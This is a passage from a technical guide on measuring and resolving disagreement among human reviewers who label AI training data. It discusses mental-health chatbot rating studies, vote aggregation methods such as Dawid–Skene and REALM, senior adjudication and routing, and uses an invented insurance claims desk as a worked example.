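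Separating occasion noise from other causes of disagreement requires having reviewers judge some cases twice without knowing it, with enough time in between to forget their first answers. The two reviewers on the desk disagree on 5% of claims. If slips and changes of mood caused all of that disagreement, each reviewer would contradict herself about as often, or on about 20 of 400 randomly chosen repeat claims. If she contradicts herself on only 4, most of the disagreement has another cause.

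*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* applies this scheme to 60,896 judgements of whether an AI answer met a stated criterion. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Occasion noise could be a large part of that 81.8%, because in a study the paper cites, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

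### Finding the cause

Leniency and pattern noise describe how reviewers differ but not why. A reviewer may score low because she has a higher standard, misread the scale or imagined a different claimant. Disagreement has four main sources, and each needs its own check.

| Source | Example on the claims desk | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Clicking "settle" by mistake | Repeat the claim later |
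| Missing information | Guessing what the claimant said on the telephone | Add the information and ask again |
| Unclear instructions | Reading "recent claims" as one year or as five | Revise the instructions and ask again |
| Different professional standards | Disagreeing on whether an inflated price deserves an investigation | Interview both reviewers |

Missing information is the best-supported explanation for professional disagreement. In a separate consensus process, physicians had tagged many of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, so doctors can evidently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question.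 However, these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling every gap would still leave most of it.

Asking reviewers whether they need more information is a useful start, but it doesn't establish why they disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* (Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues, 2026), 228 anaesthetists graded 20 written cases by how ill the patient was before surgery. Six senior colleagues had already checked that the cases contained enough information, but between 12% and 47% of the anaesthetists, depending on the case, still asked for more. In one case they split 54% to 41% between two grades but only 13% wanted more information, so they probably drew the line between the grades in different places. In another, a third wanted more information but 78% chose the same grade. Giving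 reviewers the information they asked for, then checking whether they disagree less, would test whether its absence caused the disagreement.

Instructions can be unclear about when a rule applies as well as how to apply it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using 22 safety criteria refined with clinicians over 11 rounds. When clinicians compared their ratings of 30 conversations with an AI judge's, most of the disagreement was about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. If reviewers first record on the form whether a rule applies, and then whether the answer followed it, this kind of disagreement becomes visible.

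Two reviewers who disagreed about a claim will sometimes agree when they judge it again, even if the desk has changed nothing, so the desk needs a comparison group. Suppose it collects 300 disputed claims over several months and splits them at random into three groups of 100. The same two reviewers judge the first group again unchanged, the second with notes of the telephone call added, and the third under revised instructions. They agree on 20, 55 and 45 claims respectively. Slips and second thoughts would then explain about 20 disputes in every 100, missing information another 35, and unclear instructions another 25. If those causes don't overlap, about 20 in 100 remain unexplained. The desk can find these by giving the reviewers both the notes and the revised instructions for every claim still in dispute. It can then interview the reviewers about the claims on which they still disagree.

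Interviews should come last because people can invent a principled reason for a slip. A supervisor can check a stated reason by using it to predict the reviewer's answers on new cases. If a reviewer says she marks down any draft note without a warning about uncertainty, the supervisor can show her, weeks apart, two versions of a note that differ only in that warning, and see whether she marks down the one without it.

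Sorting disputes by cause also avoids spending effort on the wrong remedy. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in a first round of ratings, then either added context or had the raters deliberate, depending on the item. Raters judged how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, ambiguity fell by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%. In a simulation, using the same remedy on every item reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other.

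### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

The best-documented case for genuine professional disagreement comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with mental health problems, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered each message, giving 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

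Before they started, the psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through all the scales, talked about what each point meant, rated practice cases, and discussed how their ratings differed. After the actual ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score, using the version that requires scores to match, and each psychiatrist's average score.

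| Factor | Intraclass correlation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
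| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every figure is below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in a common guideline. The figures may be low partly because most of the responses were rather good and so differed little. That can't fully explain them, because each pair of the psychiatrists gave exactly the same score only 31% to 38% of the time.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on high-risk subjects. Their scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Disagreement also depended on which model had written the response. On boundaries, for example, it was far greater for GPT-5 than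 for Claude 4 Sonnet or Llama 3.2. An organisation that changes its model should therefore measure agreement again.

In interviews, psychiatrists A, B and C showed different clinical outlooks. A put safety first and tended to pass responses that couldn't hurt someone. B cared most about whether a response would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, since someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not come back. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which are unavailable to a chatbot.

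They differed most on the boundaries factor, which covers whether a response makes clear what an AI can and can't do. C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is a matter of principle that better calibration could not resolve.

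### Whether calibration could have helped

The study shows that one 90-minute calibration session was not enough for these three psychiatrists, but it doesn't rule out that calibration could help. Only one person represented each outlook, so the researchers can't separate the effect of an outlook from that person's habits in using a rating scale. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the amount of occasion noise is unknown. The rating scales were new, and the researchers did not revise and retest them after seeing where the psychiatrists differed. They acknowledge in their limitations that more calibration might address some of the differences.

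The wording of the boundaries scale probably caused some of the disagreement. A score of 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 meant that it clearly stated its role and recommended professional care where needed. Presumably, many responses fit neither description because they had no disclaimer but did recommend professional care. C seems to have scored these as a 2 for lacking a disclaimer, and A as a 4 for recommending care. If the reviewers had rated separately whether the response said it came from an AI, whether it made a diagnosis and whether it recommended professional care, they might have agreed on all three. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that is a much smaller disagreement than a correlation of 0.087 suggests.

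The statistics also give less support to the idea of opposed outlooks than Jafari and colleagues claim. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which they interpret as one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. But if the psychiatrists had ranked the responses in opposite orders, the intraclass correlation would also have been negative, and it was slightly positive. C's much lower average is enough to explain the negative alpha. Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

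In describing C as the strictest rater, the paper also misreads C's high scores for harm as a sign that C saw more danger in the responses. On the printed scale, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the responses as safer than the other two psychiatrists did. C may still have had a consistent outlook, different from the one the paper describes, in which most responses were harmless but inadequate.

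The interviews are still good evidence of a real difference over disclaimers, because C's stated rule matches C's scores so closely. The researchers could have tested this by adding a one-line reminder to some responses and checking whether C's scores rose while A's stayed the same. More discussion might have persuaded A to adopt C's rule, or C to drop it, which would have raised the agreement figures without establishing which rule is better for patients. B told the interviewers that there is no objective test for a good response.

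### Whether detailed guidelines raise agreement

Bentley's team at Spring Health, a mental health company, got much higher agreement on a similar task by writing more specific rules. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their answers to 30 specific items determined a rating on each of five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77. One item covered the question that divided A and C. If a chatbot failed to remind the user that it was an AI, the rules classed this as a minor fault with low potential for harm, so the clinicians didn't have to decide how much it mattered.

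The clinicians were trained and calibrated before they began, and the researchers gave them feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Alpha was already 0.81 on the first set, before any feedback, so that level of agreement came from the rules, the initial training or the choice of clinicians. All six worked for Spring Health, which also wrote the rules, and colleagues may share an outlook even before calibration. The most common disagreement was also the most serious kind, in which one clinician rated an aspect of the conversation as best practice and another rated it as having high potential for harm. A single item could move a rating from one end of the scale to the other, so two clinicians could disagree this much because one of them missed a sentence.

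Detailed guidelines don't always help. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, had two people judge documents from TREC's mock lawsuits, using a general description of the topic for some and detailed guidelines for others. The guidelines did not significantly raise their agreement with each other or with the official labels. With only two assessors, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its result also fits what Wang found among law and library students, who did better when the guidelines could list what to look for than when the request required judgement. Making guidelines longer probably does little by itself. They should help when they settle a question that reviewers would otherwise answer differently, which examples of borderline cases can do. Soerensen and colleagues gave their anaesthetists no examples, but note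 that earlier studies found more consistent grading when clinicians had them.

Lawyers agree well when what they are looking for has a settled meaning. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine lawyers searched 50 contracts for five kinds of clause, such as one that takes effect when a company changes owner. Kappa averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on which lawyers were compared, compared with 0.31 to 0.59 in earlier studies of document review for lawsuits. Lawyers with more experience of this work agreed with one another about as much as those with less. All nine worked for the same company and knew its definitions, so Roegiest and McNulty call their figures optimistic. The lawyers also agreed more on where a clause was than on how much of the surrounding text to highlight. Models trained on each lawyer's highlights differed from one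 another about as much as the lawyers did, as happened with the intensive care consultants.

Psychiatrists can also agree closely, even about suicide risk. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), three psychiatrists graded 20 Reddit posts on a four-level scale of suicide risk, using written definitions but no calibration session. Each pair gave the same grade to 17 or 18 of the posts and never differed by more than one level. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.94 and 0.96. The sample was very small, all three psychiatrists worked in one hospital department, and one of them had written the definitions. Even so, the contrast with Jafari and colleagues suggests that psychiatrists may agree on how much danger a person is in and still disagree about what a chatbot should say to them.

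### What to do about a real disagreement

Once an organisation has ruled out the other causes, it still has to decide what to put in the training data. Averaging the scores can produce a label that describes nothing in the response. If A gives a response 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3. On that scale, a 3 means a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, which neither psychiatrist saw in the response.

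An organisation can let an authority settle disagreements between reviewers. This suits work in which one person or body is answerable for the result, as when a lawyer certifies a document production. The model then learns a single standard that the organisation can publish and defend. Jafari and colleagues object that adjudication in psychiatry would force an expert to give up a defensible clinical view. The organisation can partly meet this objection by asking reviewers to apply its rule even when they disagree with it, and by recording their disagreement. The larger risk is that the authority is wrong and no reviewer's label contradicts it.

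An organisation can **narrow the task** by asking reviewers only for facts about a response, on which they may agree even when they disagree about its overall quality. The organisation then makes the value judgement itself, as Spring Health did in its rules on reminders. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability for each factor separately, and combining scores in the usual way only where reliability is adequate. Narrowing the task makes the data cleaner, but it can also remove what specialists are there to judge. A chatbot could pass every factual check on disclaimers and referrals and still be so cold that the user leaves, as B feared.

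The organisation can record the distribution of reviewers' views instead of a single label. If two reviewers would refer a claim and one would settle it, the organisation can record that split and train the model to predict it. In testing, it then won't count the model as simply wrong when its answer matches a reasonable minority view. The system can also send cases with a predicted split to a person, which is most valuable on high-risk subjects. The drawback is the number of reviewers needed. If 60% of all qualified investigators would refer a certain claim, a random panel of three would be unanimous 28% of the time, and the record would show no disagreement.

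**An organisation can model each standard separately.** Reviewers state their outlook before they start, and the organisation keeps their labels apart or gives the model the standard behind each label. Jafari and colleagues suggest this for services with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, which could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits people in immediate danger. They also mention jury learning, in which a developer chooses whose views a model represents and in what proportions. These methods preserve coherent positions that averaging would blur, but they leave fewer labels for each standard, and with one reviewer per standard the model would learn that person's quirks too. Someone must also choose which standard applies to each user, which is difficult for a general-purpose chatbot because it often can't distinguish a curious user from one in crisis.

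An organisation that keeps several views in its data still has to decide which one to act on. A chatbot either reminds a distressed user that it is an AI or it doesn't, and a claim is either sent to the investigation unit or not. If nobody chooses, the answer will depend on which reviewers happened to be available when the organisation collected its labels.

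## Combining judgements and sending cases to the right reviewer

When reviewers disagree about professional standards, an organisation has to choose between their views, but if a question has one right answer, the organisation can combine their answers as separate pieces of evidence. How much this helps depends on how accurate each reviewer is and whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

### Majority votes

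Suppose three contractors on the invented claims desk each judge 80% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right on 89.6% of claims, because all three are right on 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

A vote can also make the labels worse. If an investigator is right on 90% of claims, two contractors are each right on 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right on only 79.2%. The contractors correct the investigator on 3.6% of claims but outvote her on 14.4% where she was right.

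### Weighting votes by reliability

If a reviewer is right with probability $p$ on every claim, she is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to answer "refer" on a claim that needs investigating as on one that doesn't. When reviewers err independently, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{needs referral})}{P(\text{does not})} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

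Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that need investigating, and $v_i$ is +1 if reviewer $i$ answers "refer" and −1 if she answers "settle". Each vote therefore has a weight of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds of that reviewer being right.

The investigator's weight is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, and each contractor's is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. If half the claims need investigating, the first term is zero and her answer should prevail even when both contractors disagree with her. The weighted vote is then right 90% of the time, as she is alone, so the desk gains nothing by paying for the contractors' answers. Two colleagues could overrule her only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

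On the live desk only 10% of claims need investigating, so the first term is −2.20. This exactly cancels a "refer" vote from the investigator, leaving an even chance that the claim needs investigating. If a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity differ, her "refer" and "settle" votes need separate weights.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Now suppose the contractors all misjudge the same 10% of claims and err independently on the rest. Each is still right on 80% of claims overall.

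| Contractors voting | Independent mistakes | One claim in ten fools everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Because the contractors share a blind spot, the majority can't be right on more than 90% of claims, however many contractors vote. Log-odds weights don't help, because the formula counts nine people repeating one mistake as nine separate pieces of evidence. The desk can check its gold items for this problem. Two contractors would both be wrong on 4% of them if their mistakes were independent, but on 11% with the shared blind spot.

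### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Setting the weights requires knowing each reviewer's accuracy, which a short test measures poorly. For someone who gets 24 of 30 gold items right, the 95% confidence interval allows a weight from about 0.4 to 2.4. The labels reviewers give in their ordinary work provide more evidence, because a reviewer who keeps disagreeing when colleagues agree with one another is probably the one making mistakes.

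Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use that evidence. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where nobody knows the true answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each reviewer's error table, which gives the chance of each answer she might give for each possible true answer.
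3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each case in proportion to those probabilities, until the results hardly change.

In the next table, three invented reviewers, Amira, Ben and Chloe, have each labelled the same 100 claims. R means "refer" and S means "settle".

| Amira, Ben, Chloe | Claims | Majority | Chance of needing referral after one round |
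|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, R | 14 | Refer | 99% |
| R, R, S | 12 | Refer | 93% |
| R, S, R | 12 | Refer | 93% |
| S, R, R | 2 | Refer | 22% |
| R, S, S | 3 | Settle | 67% |
| S, R, S | 15 | Settle | 4% |
| S, S, R | 15 | Settle | 4% |
| S, S, S | 27 | Settle | 1% |

The majority would refer 40 claims and settle 60. Amira's sensitivity and specificity are both 95% when measured against those answers. Ben and Chloe each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 75%.

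Amira would settle two claims that Ben and Chloe would refer. Since 40% of claims need referral, the probability that a claim needs referral and gets these three answers is 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0098. The probability that it doesn't need referral and gets the same answers is 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0356. The chance that such a claim needs referral is therefore 0.0098 out of 0.0454, or 22%, so Amira's answer now prevails. Her answer also prevails on the three claims that only she would refer. When the desk recalculates the error tables, Ben's and Chloe's sensitivity falls to 65% and their specificity to 72%, while Amira's figures rise slightly.

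*SkillAggregation* (2024) gives pseudocode for the two-answer version, which stops when the error tables change by less than a chosen amount or after a set number of rounds.

### When the method goes wrong

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, under its assumptions, the Dawid–Skene method converges on the right answers about as fast as any method could. One assumption is that a reviewer does equally well on every case with the same true answer. That doesn't hold for a handler who is excellent on most honest claims but very poor on honest claims with handwritten receipts. The method's repeated steps can also settle on a solution that isn't the best one. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) notes that they are guaranteed only to reach a point where further rounds change nothing.

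The most serious failure happens when most reviewers share an error. Suppose 40 of 100 claims need investigating, and 20 of the other 60, which are all honest, have handwritten receipts. An investigator judges all 100 correctly. Two handlers agree with her except that they also refer the 20 honest claims with handwritten receipts, so the majority vote refers 60 claims. Measured against that vote, the handlers appear perfect and the investigator appears to have missed a third of the claims that needed referral. Recalculating doesn't change this result, and the method ends up treating 20 wrong answers as certain.

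The desk can reduce this risk by keeping the answers to its gold items fixed while the method estimates the others. The gold items must include honest claims with handwritten receipts, and the desk should estimate separate error tables for that kind of claim.

### Learning reliability while training the model

Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method need several labels per case, but many organisations can afford only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reviewers' reliability during the model's own training, so one label per case is enough. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

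$$P(\text{label } y) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

$P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$, $K$ is the number of possible answers, and $\beta_i$ is reviewer $i$'s expertise, from 0 for pure guessing to 1. Training adjusts the model and the $\beta$ values together. It requires a record of who gave each label, but not of who was right.

For example, the model might give a claim a 10% chance of needing referral, while a reviewer answers "refer". If her $\beta$ is 0.8, the formula gives her label a probability of 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. The 0.08 comes from expertise and is 44% of the total, so her label changes the model 44% as much as it would in ordinary training. For a reviewer with a $\beta$ of 0.2, the figure is 5%.

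Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four datasets that recorded every annotator's label. People had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks (WikiAttack) or toxic (WikiToxicity), whether sentences from film reviews were positive (SentPolarity), and which emotion Reddit comments expressed (GoEmotions). The table gives the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model trained on all the labels for each item.

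| Dataset | REALM | All labels, treated equally | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 93.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 70.2% |

On the three datasets whose annotators varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 2.3 points across two model sizes. With only one label per item, it beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 7.7 points. It made no real difference on GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar quality did the labelling.

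The gains are probably larger than an ordinary employer would see, because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct answers in each dataset, for example the best 150 and the worst 150 on WikiAttack. An organisation that has already tested its reviewers would have few as inaccurate as the worst group.

In simulations, Ghiasvand and colleagues gave three annotators different error rates. When one was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, REALM's average lead over ordinary training in the largest model was 17.3 points if errors were random, but 4.8 points if each annotator's errors followed a fixed rule. They think systematic errors make it harder to tell which annotators are reliable.

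The design of the simulation may explain more of the fall. A simulated annotator who made an error moved a fixed number of places along the list of answers, and on questions with two or three options some of those moves lead back to the right answer. On the two-option dataset, the systematic-error scores were identical whatever expertise the researchers simulated, which fits this explanation. On the three datasets with four or five options, REALM's average lead was 6.9 points with systematic errors and 7.4 with random ones. But on those datasets each annotator favoured a different wrong answer, so the right answer was still the most common. The experiment therefore doesn't show that REALM can overcome a mistake that most reviewers share.

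The formula needs a fixed list of answers, so it can't be used on corrected or rewritten notes. It also gives each reviewer one level of expertise for a whole task, and it estimates that level poorly when there are only two answers. On the two-option dataset, it rated annotators who were right 90% of the time at between 0.28 and 0.44, which is a concern for a desk that chooses between referring and settling cases. The largest model had 780 million parameters, which is very small by the standards of late 2026.

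### Votes, discussion and senior adjudication

In a discussion, one reviewer can point out something the others missed, whereas a formula can only reweigh the answers people have already given. Medical imaging has some of the best evidence on what discussion adds, although practice varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 167 sets of eye images used to test AI products. Of these, 17% were labelled by one person, 26% by two and 25% by at least three, while the rest did not specify a number. Some teams settled disagreements by vote, others by discussion or by asking a senior clinician.

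In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 images for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every image they had graded differently until they agreed. Measured against the final grades, each specialist alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of cases of at least moderate disease. Taking the majority vote of their separate grades identified 88.1%, and the specialists found the other 11.9% only through discussion. The discussion also led them to define the boundaries between grades more precisely.

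These figures may overstate how well the panel performed, because its own agreed grades were the standard. The specialists did not discuss images they all agreed on, so a case that all three missed would still count as healthy.

Better labels also made it easier to tell whether the model had improved. When Krause and colleagues tested it against majority grades, sharper input images hardly seemed to help it detect mild disease. When they tested it against the discussed grades, sharper images raised its AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. They needed discussed grades for only 3,737 development images, which they used to choose the model's settings. They did most of the training on more than 1.6 million images with cheaper labels.

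Whether discussion beats voting depends on why reviewers disagree. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the panels agreed under different rules.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
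|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Accepting any reader's positive answer worked well for fractures, which are hard to spot but easy to confirm once somebody points them out. Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs, where radiologists differed on how much counted. For cloudy areas and nodules, discussion did no better than a vote. The study measured whether two panels reached the same answer, not whether it was right.

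Discussion takes a lot of reviewers' time. Each panel in Duggan's study could make up to nine readings of one image, although two rounds settled 88% of disagreements. The time needed also depends on which disagreements lead to a discussion. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists agreed unanimously on 58% of eyes, split two to one on 38% and gave three different grades to 4%. A team that discusses every difference would therefore discuss about ten times as many cases as one that accepts a two-to-one vote.

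Reviewers don't have to meet in person to resolve disagreements. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that panels that took turns commenting online agreed closely with a panel that met in person, with weighted kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. Panels that also used a checklist of features needed fewer rounds. Working online lets an organisation hide reviewers' names, as Duggan and colleagues did, so that people respond to reasons rather than seniority. It also leaves a written record that can help train other reviewers. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, non-specialists who read such discussions improved more on one of four conditions than people who saw only their own mistakes.

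Asking a senior person to settle disagreements costs less than a full discussion. The next table uses the same desk prices as before, £2 for a contractor's label and £10 for an investigator's, and assumes that investigators are right 95% of the time. The last column again assumes that one claim in ten misleads every contractor but not the investigators.

| Arrangement | Cost per claim, independent mistakes | Right, independent mistakes | Right, shared blind spot |
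|---|---|---|---|
| One contractor | £2.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Three contractors vote | £6.00 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Two contractors, investigator settles disagreements | £7.20 | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| One investigator | £10.00 | 95% | 95% |

When the two contractors make independent mistakes, senior adjudication is nearly as accurate as having an investigator read every claim, and it costs 28% less. Its accuracy falls to 88.0% if the contractors share a blind spot, because the investigator never receives the claims that both of them get wrong.

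### Choosing which reviewer to ask

Routing means sending each case to the person most likely to judge it well, instead of collecting several opinions on every case. The earlier simulation with specialised teachers gave the algorithm their true reliabilities, but a real organisation has to learn which reviewers are good at which kinds of case, and each question it asks them costs money.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that plans when to ask a question and whom to ask. In the main test, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One professor answers at random, another is barely better than random and the third is almost always right. When the program could choose the professor, it learned the value of each kind of paper much more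 accurately than when one was picked for it at random, in which case it usually failed to identify the best conference. The program that could choose also earned more reward than programs that asked all their questions at the start, but this comparison is weaker because those programs had to rely on the professor who was barely better than random.

The most accurate reviewer isn't always the most informative. Under the formula for noisy comparisons, a nearly perfect reviewer picks the better of two notes every time, however small the gap in quality. A reviewer with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if the gap is 3, so her answers over many comparisons reveal how large the gap is. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) had already chosen teachers by the expected value of their next answer, but without planning further ahead.

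Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate teachers' relative reliability by giving them all the same comparison. This requires knowing which option is better, so the desk would again need gold items. Their problems had only three kinds of item, and they acknowledge that the method would need approximations to work with a large neural network. They warn that biased reliability estimates could lead a system to stop asking some groups of people.

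Fraud review is closer to the claims desk. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues divided alerts about suspicious bank account applications among a model and nine simulated analysts. They first assigned past alerts to analysts at random, one analyst per alert. They then trained a second model on about 2,900 decisions from each analyst to predict how likely each was to be right on a given alert. A solver used these predictions to assign a batch of alerts at once, keeping the expected cost of mistakes low while staying within each analyst's daily limit.

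Assigning cases as a whole batch matters when the best reviewers are scarce. Suppose an investigator has a 95% chance of judging a simple claim correctly and a 90% chance on a hard one, while a handler's chances are 90% and 50%. The investigator is better at both but has time for only one. If she takes the hard claim and the handler takes the simple one, they will get 1.80 claims right on average, compared with 1.45 if they swap.

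Across a range of settings, the method cut the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with alternatives. The test was easier than real work because the analysts' errors followed a formula and the researchers knew whether every application was fraudulent. A real bank seldom finds out whether the applications it rejected were fraudulent.

Because staff availability also changes, Alves and colleagues advise against training the model only on the cases it is expected to keep. It would do badly on the others when analysts were away. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for testing routing rules on fraud alerts, includes settings in which some analysts are absent. An organisation should also keep sending a few cases to reviewers at random. If contractors never receive motor claims, for example, the desk can't discover that one who used to repair cars is good at reviewing them.

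A system can use its own uncertainty to choose which cases to send to people. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learning system asks people only about the decisions it is least certain about. This saves effort, but on the desk, the polished forgeries would not reach a reviewer if the model was confident they were genuine.

### A routing rule for the claims desk

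The desk already knows that claims with very polished paperwork need an investigator. Of the other 9,700 claims a month, 800 need investigating. A contractor who is right 80% of the time will correctly refer 640 of them and wrongly refer 1,780 others. Only 26% of her "refer" labels are right, compared with 98% of her "settle" labels, so the desk should spend its checking money on the referrals.

| Step | Claims | Monthly cost |
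|---|---|---|
| Investigator labels every claim with very polished paperwork | 300 | £3,000 |
| One contractor labels each of the others, and the desk accepts "settle" | 9,700 | £19,400 |
| A second contractor labels each claim the first would refer, and the desk accepts "settle" | 2,420 | £4,840 |
| Investigator decides when both would refer | 868 | £8,680 |
| Investigator checks a random sample of the claims labelled "settle" | 200 | £2,000 |
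| Total | | £37,920 |

This is £15,520 more than giving each claim to one person, and much less than the £100,000 it would cost to have investigators label everything. If the contractors' mistakes are independent, about 504 of the 9,700 claims end up labelled "refer", and 96% of those labels are right. However, 314 claims that need investigating are labelled "settle", before any corrections from the random sample. If an investigator read all 2,420 first referrals instead, that number would fall to 192, at an extra cost of £10,680. That is about £88 for each additional claim caught, so the desk should pay for it only if catching one is worth at least that much.

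The rule works better when both contractors wrongly suspect a claim than when both wrongly trust it. If both referred the same 450 honest claims with handwritten receipts, the desk would pay about £5,000 more a month, but investigators would correct nearly all of the labels. If both trusted a new kind of forgery, only the random sample could reveal it. A sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one such forgery if these forgeries make up 1% of the "settle" labels, but an 18% chance if they make up 0.1%.

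The rule needs about 228 hours of investigators' time a month. If the desk has only 150 hours, investigators can label 900 claims. The desk should keep the 300 polished claims and the random sample, then use the remaining 400 reviews for the disputed claims with the most money at stake. It can leave the other 468 disputed claims out of the training data, because two contractors' "refer" labels together are right only 59% of the time.

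## Keeping a reviewer pool reliable over time

Voting and routing rules depend on reviewers' current accuracy, but an entry test measures it only on the day of the test. Since then, reviewers may have picked up bad habits or started asking a chatbot for answers, or the policy they apply may have changed. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring its reviewers' accuracy and decide in advance what it will do when a score falls.

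### Hidden items, repeats and second reviews

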